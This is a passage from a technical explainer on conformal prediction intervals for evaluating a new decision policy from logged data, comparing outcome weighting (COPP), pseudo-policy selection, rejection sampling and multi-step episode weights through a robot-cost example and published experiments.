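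ŵ(x, y) = Σₖ P̂(y | x, Aₖ*) / Σₖ P̂(y | x, Aₖ),

where the A* are the draws from the target policy. Their synthetic experiments used h = 500 and a grid of 100 equally spaced returns. The candidates do not depend on one another, so a computer can test them in parallel. When there are only a few possible returns, as for the robot, no grid is necessary.

Because each candidate has its own threshold, the set of accepted returns can have gaps. Suppose the robot's log holds only 20 episodes, all with a cost of 1, and the engineer knows the true weights. The logged weights add up to 16.1. A candidate cost of 4 adds 1.333, so the logged episodes make up 92% of the total weight. This is above 90%, so the 90% threshold is 1, which excludes the candidate. A candidate cost of 10 adds 3, which lowers the logged share to 84%, so the threshold is infinite and the candidate stays. The prediction set therefore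 contains 1 and 10 but not 4. This happens in about 2% of logs of that length. An engineer who wants an upper bound should use 10, the largest cost in the set.

### A bound that moves from 4 to 10

With the 100 logged costs above, the 90% upper bound from ordinary conformal prediction is the 91st smallest cost, which is 4. The weighted version uses the same costs but treats them as if they came from 66, 16 and 18 episodes instead of 82, 12 and 6.

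| Candidate cost | Weight added at infinity | Share of weight at cost 1 | Share at cost 4 or less | Share at cost 10 or less | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.805 | 65.5% | 81.3% | 99.2% | 10 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 65.1% | 80.9% | 98.7% | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 64.1% | 79.6% | 97.1% | 10 |

Every candidate is at or below its threshold, so the bound is 10. Averaged over all possible logs of 100 episodes, the weighted bound covers 99% of episodes under the target policy, compared with 83% for the unweighted one. As before, coverage exceeds 90% because the costs are so coarse that no bound covers between 82% and 100% of episodes.

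The weight at infinity can change the bound. At the 80% level, a bound of 4 would be correct, since 82% of episodes under the target policy cost 4 or less. But with a candidate cost of 10, only 79.6% of the weight is at costs of 4 or less, so the method keeps the candidate and the bound is again 10. With 1,000 logged episodes in the same proportions, the share is 820/1,003, or 81.8%, and the bound falls to 4.

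In a short log, this allowance for the new point can make it impossible to exclude a heavily weighted outcome. Let S be the sum of the logged weights. For a candidate with weight 3, the threshold at the 90% level is finite only if S/(S + 3) is at least 0.9, which requires S to be at least 27. Weights average 1 under the logging policy, so S is close to the number of logged episodes. With fewer than about 27 episodes, the engineer therefore cannot exclude a cost of 10, even if every logged episode went well. If every logged episode cost 1, the minimum rises to 34 episodes, because that cost has a below-average weight.

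The interval can exclude an outcome of weight w only if the logged weights add up to at least w(1 − α)/α, which is 9w at 90% coverage, 19w at 95% and 99w at 99%. Under the weaker overlap considered earlier, where quick work made up 1% of the log and had a weight of 60, the engineer would need about 540 episodes at the 90% level, compared with nine for ordinary conformal prediction.

### Errors in the outcome model

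COPP uses its outcome model only to compute the weights, where some of the model's errors cancel. If the engineer instead simulated the target policy with the model and took the interval from the simulated quantiles, the interval's coverage would depend directly on the model.

Suppose the engineer's model gives careful work a cost of 1 with probability 0.796 and 4 with probability 0.204, and quick work costs of 1, 4 and 10 with probabilities 0.442, 0.408 and 0.15. This model understates the risk of an accident by half. When the target policy is simulated with it, 91% of episodes have a cost of 4 or less, so the 90% bound is 4. That bound actually covers only 82% of episodes. The weights computed from the same model are still correct, at 0.805, 1.333 and 3 for costs of 1, 4 and 10. For each cost, the model's error multiplies the probability by the same factor under both actions, so the factor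 cancels in the ratio. Taufiq and colleagues give a general condition under which this happens.

Other errors do not cancel, and they reduce the guaranteed coverage by up to the weight error, which is half the mean absolute difference between estimated and true weights. Wan and colleagues (2025) note that estimating the density of returns for every context and action can be difficult when its form is unknown. To avoid this, Taufiq and colleagues had earlier proposed, as future work, skipping the outcome model and training a regression to predict the action weight from the context and the return. In the robot's table above, this prediction is a simple average. Zhang and colleagues and Wan and colleagues instead select logged episodes at random so that, in each context, the selected returns follow the target policy's distribution. Neither method needs an estimate of the density of returns.

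### Fixed treatments as a shift in contexts

Two years before COPP, Lei and Candès applied weighted conformal prediction to a simpler problem, predicting a patient's outcome under one fixed treatment. They calibrated only on patients who had received that treatment. For these patients, the distribution of the return given the context is already correct, but their contexts are not representative because doctors chose whom to treat.

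Suppose doctors gave the treatment to half of the stable patients and a quarter of the frail ones. The ratio of frail to stable patients is then half as large among the treated as in the whole hospital. Lei and Candès weight each treated patient by 1/e(x), where e(x) is the probability of treatment given the context x, so stable patients get a weight of 2 and frail patients get a weight of 4. If some kind of patient never received the treatment, both the weight and the interval for that kind of patient are infinite.

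These weights depend only on the context, so each patient needs a single threshold and no grid. In a randomized trial the researchers set e(x), so the weights are exact and the coverage guarantee holds in full, however poor the fitted model is. COPP doesn't have this advantage, because its weights require the outcome distribution even when the logging policy is known.

In simulations with 1,000 subjects, Lei and Candès's method covered individual treatment effects at almost exactly the 95% target rate. Intervals from Causal Forest and X-learner, two popular methods designed for average effects, covered far fewer. Using those intervals for an individual patient confuses a mean with a single outcome, as described in the previous section. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) applies Lei and Candès's approach to policies that choose one definite action in each context, weighting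 by one over the logging policy's probability of that action.

This scheme does not fit a policy that chooses actions at random. Taking the union of separate intervals for each action is possible, but it ignores how often the target policy takes each one. For a robot that worked quickly in only 1% of episodes, the union would still reach a cost of 10, although that cost would occur in 0.3% of episodes. COPP gives a bound of 4 from the same 100 logged costs.

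Calibrating on one action also discards data. To predict the cost of always working quickly, Lei and Candès's approach would use only the 20 quick episodes out of the 100. COPP would use all 100, with weights of 0.61, 1.67 and 5 for the three costs. Taufiq and colleagues compared the two methods for fixed actions on synthetic data and found that COPP's coverage varied less between runs, especially with few calibration episodes. The gain depends on a good outcome model, because COPP needs that model to use careful episodes as evidence about quick work.

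### Experiments on synthetic data

Taufiq and colleagues tested COPP in 2022 on synthetic problems where they could control the change of policy. The context x was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Action a, numbered from 1 to 4, produced a normal return with mean a·x and standard deviation 1. Each context had one designated action, ranging from action 1 when |x| was at most 1 to action 4 when |x| was above 3. The logging policy took the designated action with probability 0.1, and the target policies took it with probability 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7. The models were neural networks trained on 1,000 episodes, with another 5,000 used for calibration. The table shows average coverage over ten runs, with average interval length in brackets. The target coverage was 90%.

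| Method | Favoured action 10% (no change) | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPP, estimated weights | 0.90 (9.08) | 0.90 (9.48) | 0.91 (9.97) |
| COPP, true weights | 0.90 (8.91) | 0.90 (9.25) | 0.90 (9.59) |
| Unweighted conformal | 0.90 (9.00) | 0.87 (9.00) | 0.85 (9.00) |
| Simulation from the outcome model | 0.90 (8.78) | 0.88 (8.94) | 0.87 (8.33) |
| Importance-weighted distribution estimate | 0.89 (24.14) | 0.91 (32.96) | 0.94 (43.12) |
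| Union of intervals for each action | 0.96 (10.66) | 0.96 (11.04) | 0.96 (11.40) |

The unweighted interval doesn't depend on the target policy, so its length stays at 9.00 while its coverage falls. Action 4 has the most extreme returns, and in the roughly one third of contexts where |x| is above 3, the last target policy takes it seven times as often as the logging policy does. COPP widens its intervals in response. At the largest shift, its intervals are about 4% longer with estimated weights than with the true weights, and their coverage is 91% instead of 90%.

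The importance-weighted distribution estimate, a variant of the estimator by Huang and colleagues described earlier, has adequate coverage but gives the same interval for every context. That interval must cover returns at both very negative and very positive x, which makes it up to four times as long as COPP's. Quantile models trained on weighted data without conformal calibration covered only 82% of returns with no change of policy and 70% at the largest change.

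A second experiment used continuous actions, and its target policies added a fixed amount to every action. Adding 1 reduced the coverage of unweighted intervals to 82%, and adding 2 reduced it to 60%. COPP's coverage stayed close to 90% for moderate changes but fell below that for the largest, where the logging and target policies hardly overlapped and the estimated weights were poor. With the true weights, COPP still reached 90%.

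Even with the true weights, the intervals had an average length of 7.57 when the change was 2, whereas an interval centred on the new returns would need only about 4.7. The weights correct the threshold, but the quantile models behind the score were trained on the log, so they still centred the interval on the old policy's returns. Training them on weighted data could move the centre, as Taufiq and colleagues suggest, but the poor results for weighted quantile models show that this is not always easy.

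### Why ignoring the shift can err in either direction

The second part of the 2022 study used the Microsoft Ranking dataset, which records how relevant websites were to users on a scale from 0 to 4. In each episode, a policy recommended one of five websites. With probability 0.5, the logging policy chose the website that a trained model ranked highest. The target policies did so with probabilities from 0.5 down to 0.1. With 5,000 calibration episodes and ten runs, COPP covered 89% to 91% of outcomes for every target policy. Unweighted conformal prediction covered 91% with no change of policy and 96% at the largest change, so ignoring the shift made the sets too large here.

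A short calculation explains both results. Let q be the unweighted threshold from a long log. The interval's coverage under the target policy is the average, under the logging policy, of the weight times a variable that is 1 when the score is at most q and 0 otherwise. Since the weights average 1,

coverage under the target policy = coverage under the logging policy + Cov(weight, covered),

where the last term is the covariance, under the logging policy, between an episode's weight and whether the interval covers it. If the target policy favours outcomes that the interval misses, the covariance is negative and coverage falls. For the robot's bound of 4, the covariance is −0.12 for the target policy and +0.03 for the more careful policy considered earlier, which works quickly in 10% of episodes.

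Taufiq and colleagues found that unweighted prediction sets built from a single log can cover too many or too few outcomes, depending on the target policy. They turned six standard classification datasets into decision problems in which the action is a guess at the label and the outcome is whether the guess is right. The logging policy chose a classifier's preferred label half of the time. On the Letter dataset, unweighted sets covered 99% of outcomes when the target policy chose that label 95% of the time, and 81% when it did so 5% of the time. COPP's coverage ranged from 91% to 95% on Letter, and from 90% to 95% across all six datasets. It exceeded the target coverage partly because the logging policy was estimated. With the true logging policy, coverage on Letter ranged from 88% to 92%, closer to the target coverage but slightly below it for some policies, because the outcome model was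 still an estimate.

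## Can logged episodes be selected so that they look like the new policy's?

Instead of estimating outcome weights, as COPP does, an engineer can randomly discard logged episodes so that the returns of the remaining ones follow the target policy's distribution.

### Why matching actions fails

Zhang and colleagues prove that an obvious rule for selecting episodes generally produces the wrong mixture of actions. Under this rule, the engineer draws an action from the target policy for each logged episode and keeps the episode if that action matches the recorded one.

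In the robot's log, 80% of episodes are careful, and each of these has a 0.4 chance of a match, so careful matches make up 32% of the log. Quick matches make up 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The engineer therefore keeps 44% of the log, and 0.12/0.44 = 27% of the kept episodes are quick, compared with 60% under the target policy. Only 8% of the kept episodes cost 10, so with a long log the 90% bound is still 4, which covers only 82% of episodes under the target policy.

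Matching fails because an action that is rare in the log has few chances to match. Among kept episodes with context x, the share of action a is

π\*(a | x) π_b(a | x) / Σₐ′ π\*(a′ | x) π_b(a′ | x),

when it should be π\*(a | x). The mixture can even move in the wrong direction. If the target policy worked quickly in 40% of episodes, the kept set would contain 14% quick episodes, fewer than the 20% in the log.

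Matching does work if the target policy is deterministic (it always takes the same action in a given context), because only episodes with that action can match. It also works if the logging policy chose uniformly at random, because its probabilities then cancel in the formula. More generally, matching works whenever the logging policy is equally likely to take each action that the target policy may take.

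### The pseudo-policy

Zhang and colleagues keep the matching step but draw the actions from a different policy. Their pseudo-policy ρ is an artificial policy that nobody ever runs. It takes each action with a probability proportional to the action's importance weight:

ρ(a | x) = [π\*(a | x) / π_b(a | x)] / v(x), where v(x) = Σₐ π\*(a | x) / π_b(a | x).

An episode with action a enters the log with probability π_b(a | x) and matches with probability ρ(a | x). The logging probability cancels in their product, leaving π\*(a | x)/v(x). Since v(x) is the same for every action, actions in the kept episodes occur in the target policy's proportions. The returns of these episodes in context x therefore follow the target policy's return distribution, whatever its form.

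The robot's action weights are 0.5 for careful work and 3 for quick work. Dividing each by their sum, 3.5, gives the pseudo-policy's probabilities, 1/7 for careful and 6/7 for quick. Careful matches make up 0.8/7 of the log and quick matches 1.2/7, so the kept set contains 2/7 of the episodes and has the correct mix of 40% careful and 60% quick.

From 100 logged episodes, the engineer keeps an average of about 29, of which about five cost 10. With exactly 29 episodes, the 90% bound is the 27th smallest cost. This bound is 10 if at least three of the episodes cost 10, which happens about 91% of the time. Average coverage with 29 episodes is 98%, close to the 99% of the weighted method in the previous section.

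### Repairing the contexts

Selection corrects the returns within each context, but it also changes how often each context appears. An episode with context x is kept with probability 1/v(x), which is the sum of π\*(a | x)/v(x) over the actions. Contexts in which the two policies differ a lot have a large v(x), so more of their episodes are discarded.

Suppose that half of the robot's episodes take place on a wet floor and that the log records this. On dry floors, the target policy raises the share of quick work from 20% to 60%, as before, and v is 3.5. On wet floors, both policies work quickly half of the time, so both weights are 1 and v is 2. The engineer keeps 2/7 of the dry episodes and 1/2 of the wet ones, so 64% of the kept episodes are wet. If quick work causes an accident with probability 0.5 on a wet floor and 0.1 on a dry one, accidents occur in 18% of the kept episodes, but the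 target policy would cause them in 15.5% of its episodes.

This is an ordinary covariate shift, because only the distribution of contexts is wrong. Weighting each kept episode by v(x) corrects it, because 2/7 × 3.5 and 1/2 × 2 both equal 1. Like the weights for fixed treatments in the previous section, v(x) does not depend on the return, so the engineer doesn't need COPP's grid.

The complete method has five steps:

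1. Split the log into training and calibration episodes. If the logging policy is unknown, estimate it from the training episodes.
2. For every episode in both parts, draw an action from the pseudo-policy and keep the episode if the action matches the recorded one.
3. Fit models of a lower and an upper quantile of the return to the kept training episodes.
4. Compute the quantile-based score of every kept calibration episode.
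5. Give each of these episodes the weight v(xᵢ), put the new episode's weight v(x) at infinity, and widen the quantile range by the weighted 1 − α quantile of the scores.

When the logging policy is known, Zhang and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α for a log of any length. When they estimate the policy, they prove that coverage reaches 1 − α in the limit of many training episodes, provided that the average error in 1/π_b tends to zero. This requirement is strict for rare actions, because mistaking a probability of 0.01 for 0.02 changes its reciprocal from 100 to 50, whereas mistaking 0.50 for 0.51 hardly changes it. Neither result requires an accurate model of the returns.

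Selecting the training episodes as well lets the quantile models learn from returns that already follow the target policy. COPP's models learn from the unselected log, which is why its intervals in the previous section stayed centred on the old policy's returns. With selected training episodes, if the logging policy is known and the quantile estimates converge to the target policy's true quantiles, the interval converges to the one between those quantiles.

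### Selection without context weights

*Rejection sampling*, a different selection rule, makes the context weights unnecessary. This old technique turns samples from one distribution into samples from another, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) applied it to calibration data. Wan and colleagues use it for a change of policy. They keep each episode with probability w/B, where w is its action weight and B is the largest weight in any context. The kept episodes then follow the target policy's joint distribution of contexts and returns exactly. The rule also works for continuous actions such as drug doses, where the pseudo-policy method fails because a drawn dose would almost never match the recorded one.

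For the robot, B is 3, so the engineer keeps every quick episode and one careful episode in six.

| Selection rule | Careful episodes kept | Quick episodes kept | Share of log kept | Quick share of kept set | Share costing 10 | 90% bound, long log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | 100% | 20% | 6% | 4 |
| Matching the target policy | 40% | 60% | 44% | 27% | 8% | 4 |
| Matching the pseudo-policy | 14% | 86% | 29% | 60% | 18% | 10 |
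| Rejection sampling | 17% | 100% | 33% | 60% | 18% | 10 |

How the policy change is spread over contexts determines which of the two valid rules keeps more data. If the policy does not change, rejection sampling keeps every episode, while the pseudo-policy chooses uniformly among the actions and, with two actions, needlessly discards half the log. But if the policies agree in 99% of contexts and one action in the remaining 1% has a weight of 60, rejection sampling keeps only one episode in 60, while the pseudo-policy keeps half of the episodes in the unaffected contexts.

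### Weighting every episode instead

Discarding 71 of 100 episodes is wasteful, since each of them had some chance of surviving. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a variant that keeps the whole calibration set and multiplies each episode's context weight by its probability of selection. For an episode with context x and action a, this gives

ρ(a | x) · v(x) = π\*(a | x) / π_b(a | x).

The calibration weight is the ordinary action weight, so the effective sample size of the robot's 100 episodes is 50, compared with about 29 after selection.

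In the previous section, action weights could not be used because the new episode has no action yet. The variant avoids this problem by treating the new episode differently from the logged ones. In the proof, the new episode's weight remains v(x), the sum of the weights of all possible actions. For the robot, v(x) is 3.5, which is more than the weight of either action.

The proof uses the law of large numbers, so it applies to long logs, but Zhang and colleagues state that coverage is also guaranteed for short logs when the logging policy is known. They are right. If the new episode's action were known, its correct weight would be 0.5 or 3, and the usual weighted argument would guarantee coverage. Using 3.5 instead puts more weight at infinity, which can only raise the threshold, so coverage cannot fall. The largest action weight, 3, would also be enough for the same reason.

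The larger weight matters mainly in short logs. A finite 90% bound now requires the logged weights to add up to at least 9 × 3.5 = 31.5, which takes about 32 episodes. Selection needs nine kept episodes for a finite bound. Because it keeps 2/7 of logged episodes on average, it also needs an average of 31.5 logged episodes.

### Repeating the selection

Selection also makes the interval depend on random draws unrelated to the robot. With the 100 logged costs from the previous section and a target coverage of 80%, the bound is 4 in about 40% of selections and 10 in the rest. Two engineers with the same log could therefore disagree about whether the policy meets a cost limit of 5.

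Zhang and colleagues reduce this variation by repeating the selection many times and combining the results using p-values. A candidate return's p-value is the share of the total weight, including the new episode's, on scores at least as large as the candidate's. If five of 29 kept episodes cost 10, the p-value of a cost of 10 is (5 + 1)/(29 + 1) = 0.2. The interval from a single selection contains the returns whose p-value is above α.

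The combined method computes a p-value for each of B selections and takes their γ-quantile, which is the median when γ is 1/2. It excludes a return if this quantile is at most αγ. With γ = 1/2 and α = 0.1, this is the same as computing B intervals with 95% coverage and excluding only the returns that at least half of them exclude. Each interval misses the true return with probability at most αγ, so the expected share of intervals that miss it is also at most αγ. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this share reaches γ is at most αγ/γ = α, which bounds the probability that the combined method excludes the true return. The intervals need not be independent, which is essential because they all come from the same log.

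In their experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues used individual intervals with 90% coverage instead of 95%, because the stricter setting made the combined intervals wider. The theorem then guarantees only 80% coverage for the combined intervals. They report coverage close to 90% in their experiments, but this may not hold in other settings. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), which presents a later method for long episodes, keeps the stricter setting in its version of the vote.

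For the robot at the 80% level, all the engineers obtain the same bound of 10 even under the looser rule, given enough repetitions, because fewer than half of the selections exclude a cost of 10.

### Simulations with one and two decisions

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic logs of 2,000 episodes, with a target coverage of 90%. They used three quarters of each log for training and the rest for calibration. They estimated the logging policy with logistic regression and the quantiles with random forests, then measured coverage on 10,000 new episodes. They repeated this 100 times for each setting.

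In the one-decision problem, the context consisted of four numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and there were two actions, 0 and 1. Action 1 doubled the random noise in the return. The two-decision problem had a new context before the second action and a single return at the end. There, the method draws a pseudo-action for each decision and keeps an episode only if both match the logged actions. Each problem also had a harder version, in which irrelevant variables were added to the context to bring it to 100 variables.

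When episodes were selected by matching the target policy's actions, the intervals covered clearly less than 90% of returns. The formula for the kept mixture helps explain why. When all four context variables equal 0.5, the logging policy takes action 1 with probability 18% and the target policy with probability 38%, but only 12% of the matched episodes have action 1. The matched set therefore contains even fewer of the noisy action-1 episodes than the log does, which makes the intervals too narrow.

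Confidence intervals for the mean return also covered too few outcomes, because they ignored the spread of single returns around the mean. Zhang and colleagues built these intervals with two standard methods, importance weighting and a doubly robust method that combines the weights with a model of the mean return. To make the intervals specific to a context, they averaged over logged episodes with similar contexts. Coverage was too low even at the degree of similarity that gave the best coverage, which they chose by hand.

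The pseudo-policy method and its variants reached 90% coverage in most cases. Repeating the selection made the results much less variable. Weighting all episodes helped most in the two-decision problem, where selection leaves little data. At average values of the two contexts, an episode has about an 18% chance of matching at both decisions, so selection would keep only about 90 of the 500 calibration episodes. In a further simulation with three, four and five decisions, coverage was still generally close to 90%, but the number of selected episodes falls exponentially with the number of decisions.

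Later work has compared selection and weighting more systematically, though for covariate shift rather than a change of policy. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* required every method to reach 95% coverage for at least 95% of calibration sets, and measured how much wider the resulting intervals were than those of the standard weighted method, which lacks this guarantee. For a mild shift with a largest weight of about 4 and 2,000 calibration points, rejection sampling added 10% to the width and weighting all points added 13%. In another design, a rare subgroup grew from 0.05% to 1% of the population, which gave its members a weight of 21. Rejection sampling kept about 5% of the data and added 37% to the width, while weighting added 19%. With 20,000 points, the increases fell to 8% for rejection sampling and 5% for weighting.

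The largest weights accounted for most of the difference in the rare-subgroup design. With 2,000 points, capping them and allowing for the resulting error reduced the added width to 12% for rejection sampling and 14% for weighting. So selection is not always more wasteful than weighting, but it is vulnerable to a few extreme weights if they are not capped.

### When the outcome model is wrong

Suppose the robot's engineer has fitted an outcome model that misses the effect of quick work and predicts the same costs for both actions. COPP then gives every cost a weight of 1 and, with a long log, returns the uncorrected bound of 4, which covers 82% of episodes. The pseudo-policy uses only the action probabilities, so its bound is 10 regardless of the model.

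Zhang and colleagues tested this on the one-decision problem with 500 calibration episodes. They computed outcome weights from the true distribution of returns and from a version distorted by random noise. Weighting by outcomes failed to reach the target coverage with the distorted distribution. Matching the target policy's actions failed when that policy was random, as the theory predicts. The pseudo-policy method succeeded in all four combinations of a correct or distorted distribution and a random or deterministic target policy.

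They also repeated the four-action simulation of Taufiq and colleagues, described in the previous section, and implemented COPP with a correct and an incorrect outcome model. COPP's coverage was sensitive to the choice of model, but the pseudo-policy method's was not. Every method in this comparison had a correctly specified model of the logging policy, so the simulation did not test robustness to a wrong model of that policy, which would also distort the selection.

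A 2025 simulation by Wan and colleagues confirmed the weakness with continuous actions. The true returns followed a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution, but COPP modelled them as a single normal distribution. In 1,000 repetitions with 2,000 logged episodes, COPP's coverage generally fell below the 80% target. Rejection sampling followed by ordinary conformal prediction reached the target in most cases. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that selection reduces the sample size and makes the intervals more conservative.

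Taufiq and colleagues had already proposed a partial remedy in an appendix, the regression that predicts action weights from the context and the return. They prove that the correct outcome weight is the function f that minimizes

E[(π\*(A | X)/π_b(A | X) − f(X, Y))²]

under the logging policy, so a neural network could learn the weights directly.

The remedy is only partial because the regression can also be wrong. When the logging policy is known exactly, the pseudo-policy's weights have no error, but the regression's weights can still be inaccurate if the regression is too rigid or has too little data on rare, bad outcomes. Taufiq and colleagues did not test the idea in their experiments.

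### An experiment with two million users

Zhang and colleagues also applied their methods to data from an online experiment with two million daily active users of a large short-video platform. When users opened the app for the first time in a day, the company could show a pop-up that recommended the search function. Some users found the pop-ups annoying, so the company wanted a policy that would show the pop-ups only to some users. The context was each user's past use of the app and its search function, and the return was how often the user searched afterwards. The logging policy was known, so the guarantee for logs of any length applied.

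They used half of the data to learn a policy and the other half to evaluate it. Within the second half, they repeatedly built intervals from nine tenths of the users and measured coverage on the remaining tenth, with a target of 90%.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-policy, one selection | 91.0% |
| Pseudo-policy, 100 selections combined | 90.5% |
| All episodes weighted | 89.6% |
| All episodes weighted, 100 intervals combined | 90.4% |

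These results are close to the target even though the number of searches per user had a very heavy tail. But the test users came from the same experiment, so the figures are estimates from logged data, not results of running the learned policy. Zhang and colleagues also give no interval lengths, so we cannot judge how informative the intervals were. If the learned policy is deterministic, as optimal policies usually are, the pseudo-policy is identical to the target policy. Simple matching with the same context weights would then have worked equally well, and only the simulations would test the pseudo-policy where it is needed.

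## What happens when an episode contains many decisions?

A patient in intensive care may receive a new dose every few hours, and a warehouse may reorder stock every day. Each decision changes the situation in which the next one is made, so the steps of an episode depend on one another. The conformal argument still works, but the two policies differ a little at every step, and over a long episode these differences can leave the engineer with very few useful records.

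### The episode as the unit of data

The steps of an episode are not exchangeable, because later steps follow from earlier ones. For example, if quick work wears out the robot's gripper, accidents cluster towards the end of the episode. The engineer can solve this by treating the whole episode as one data point, with a start state x and a return y. As long as the start states are independent draws from one distribution and the logging policy stays fixed, these pairs are independent and identically distributed, even if the steps within an episode depend strongly on one another. This makes the sample smaller, since a log of 1,000 episodes with 50 steps each contains 1,000 data points instead of 50,000.

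In *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, Dietterich and Hostetler (2022) used this argument for a fixed policy. They wanted a band that contains the reward accumulated so far at every step of the episode, so that an operator could see in advance how a task might unfold. For each step, they fit a lower and an upper quantile of this reward given the start state. An episode's score is the largest amount by which its accumulated reward leaves this range at any step, measured in units of that step's typical deviation. Because each episode has one score, ordinary split conformal prediction can be applied to the scores.

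A single score for the whole episode also gives narrower bands than a separate interval for each step. In a simulation with ten strongly correlated quantities and a target of 80%, separate intervals whose error rates added up to 20% were 33% wider. Dietterich and Hostetler then tested the bands on a simulated river network, using a policy for controlling an invasive plant over 50 steps. Across four coverage levels and four dataset sizes, the conformal bands reached the target in all 16 cases, allowing for sampling error, while the fitted quantiles without calibration missed it in all 16.

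### The weight of a start state and a return

When the policy changes, each pair (x, y) needs an outcome weight, as in the one-decision case. Foffano and colleagues derived it for many decisions in 2023. The probability of a particular sequence of states, actions and rewards is a product of two kinds of factors. The policy supplies the probability of each action, and the environment supplies the probabilities of each reward and each next state. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains is the product of the action weights,

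ρ = [π\*(a₁ | x₁) / π_b(a₁ | x₁)] · … · [π\*(a_H | x_H) / π_b(a_H | x_H)],

where H is the number of decisions. Call ρ the episode weight. The probability of a return y under the target policy is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences that start in x and add up to y. Each of these probabilities is ρ times the one under the logging policy. Dividing the sum by the probability of y under the logging policy gives

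w(x, y) = E_b[ρ | start state x, return y].

The outcome weight is therefore the average episode weight among logged episodes that share a start state and a return. Foffano and colleagues prove that an interval built with the true weights covers the return of a new episode with probability at least 1 − α.

The robot example illustrates this when an episode consists of several tasks. Before each task, the robot chooses between careful and quick work with the same probabilities as before. The costs of different tasks are independent, and the return is the total cost. With two tasks, a total cost of 11 means that one task cost 1 and the other cost 10. The task that cost 10 was quick, with an action weight of 3. The task that cost 1 was careful in 72 of 82 cases and quick in the other 10, so the episode weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 or 3 × 3 = 9. The average weight for a total cost of 11 is therefore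 1.5 × 72/82 + 9 × 10/82 = 2.41. Dividing the probability of this total under the target policy, 0.238, by its probability under the logging policy, 0.098, gives the same result up to rounding.

The correction matters more in longer episodes. With ten tasks per episode and a long log, unweighted conformal prediction gives a 90% bound of 28, while the correct bound is 46. The unweighted bound covers only 47% of episodes under the target policy, compared with 82% when each episode had one task.

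### What each further decision costs

Longer episodes also make the correction harder, because products of many action weights are very uneven. In a log of ten-task episodes, the 0.6% of episodes with six or more quick tasks carry 63% of the total weight.

The effective sample size n_eff, introduced earlier as a rule of thumb, measures this loss. If n independent observations have the same variance, their weighted average has the same variance as a plain average of n_eff such observations. In a long log, n_eff is close to n divided by the mean squared weight, because the weights average 1 under the logging policy. With one task, the mean squared action weight is 2, so half of the data is effectively lost. With K independent tasks, the mean squared episode weight is 2^K, so n_eff is about n/2^K.

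Selecting episodes wastes even more data. The pseudo-policy must match the logged action at all K decisions, so it keeps (2/7)^K of the episodes, while rejection sampling keeps (1/3)^K. The table shows how many of 100,000 logged episodes remain.

| Tasks per episode | Kept by the pseudo-policy | Kept by rejection sampling | Effective sample size, episode weights | Effective sample size, true outcome weights |
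|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,571 | 33,333 | 50,000 | 77,800 |
| 2 | 8,163 | 11,111 | 25,000 | 60,600 |
| 5 | 190 | 412 | 3,125 | over 28,500 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 98 | over 8,100 |

With ten tasks, the pseudo-policy is expected to keep less than one episode, while weighting retains the equivalent of about 98. Zhang and colleagues point out that this exponential loss is unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment. The much better figures in the last column apply only if the engineer already knows the outcome weights, which in practice have to be estimated from the same uneven episode weights.

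The effective share of the log falls more slowly when the two policies are more similar. If the target policy worked quickly 25% of the time instead of 60%, the mean squared weight per task would be only 1.016, and the effective share would be 86% after ten tasks and 21% after a hundred. Small policy changes can therefore be evaluated over much longer episodes than large ones.

Recent theory supports using the mean squared weight. In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) studies how much the coverage of an interval from one fixed calibration set differs from its target. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n exactly when the mean squared weight is finite, regardless of the largest possible weight.

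The same theory shows that n_eff can be too optimistic. Let F be the share of target-policy outcomes at or below some bound. The variance of the weighted estimate of F is approximately

E_b[w² (1{outcome within the bound} − F)²] / n,

while the rule of thumb gives E_b[w²] · F(1 − F) / n. The true variance is larger when the heaviest weights belong to outcomes beyond the bound, which is typical when a new policy is riskier than the old one. For ten tasks, a bound of 46 and 100,000 episode weights, the rule of thumb implies a standard error of 2.7 percentage points for the estimated coverage. The full formula gives 4.9 points.

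Uneven weights also increase the new episode's share of the total weight, which can make a heavily weighted outcome impossible to exclude, as with the short logs earlier. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), which uses weighted conformal prediction to detect anomalies, links this problem to a small n_eff.

For the robot, this happens even with the true outcome weights. A total cost of 100 requires an accident in all ten tasks, which occurs about once in 28 million episodes under the target policy. But its weight is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and the logged weights add up to only about 100,000. When the engineer tests this cost, more than a third of the total weight is therefore at infinity, and the method cannot exclude the cost. Costs of 88, 91 and 94 stay in the set for the same reason, although the method excludes everything between 46 and 88. If the engineer uses the largest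 cost in the set as the bound, the bound is 100, the worst possible cost. Excluding a cost of 100 would take about 531,000 logged episodes.

### Estimating the weight

Foffano and colleagues considered three ways to estimate the outcome weight: simulation, averaging within cells, and regression.

One can extend COPP's approach to many decisions by fitting a model of the environment to the training episodes, simulating many episodes from x under each policy, and comparing how often the return equals y. This requires a good model of every transition and reward, and it wastes most of the computation because few simulated episodes end with a return of exactly y. It would help somewhat to simulate everything except the last reward, then use the model to compute the probability that this reward brings the return to y. Even so, Foffano and colleagues found that the method, which had worked for single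 decisions, did not work for sequences and took far more computation than the alternatives.

Averaging within cells applies the formula for w(x, y) directly. It groups the training episodes by start state and return, and takes the mean episode weight in each group, or cell. This needs no model of the environment, but it requires a finite number of start states and returns, with enough episodes in every cell. An accurate average can require many episodes. In 100,000 ten-task episodes of the robot example, the most common total cost is 13, which occurs about 20,000 times. The average weight in this cell still has a standard error of about 23% of its true value, because a few episodes with many quick tasks dominate the average. Cells with high total costs, which matter most for safety, contain far fewer episodes.

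Regression trains a function f(x, y) to predict the episode weight, as Taufiq and colleagues had suggested for single decisions. It can handle continuous states and returns because it shares information across similar episodes. But the weights are hard to learn when most are close to zero and a few are very large. In the ten-task log, 88% of episodes have a weight of about 0.2 or less, although the mean is 1. Foffano and colleagues report that most function approximators would learn to output zero, and that the method performed poorly when the policies differed greatly.

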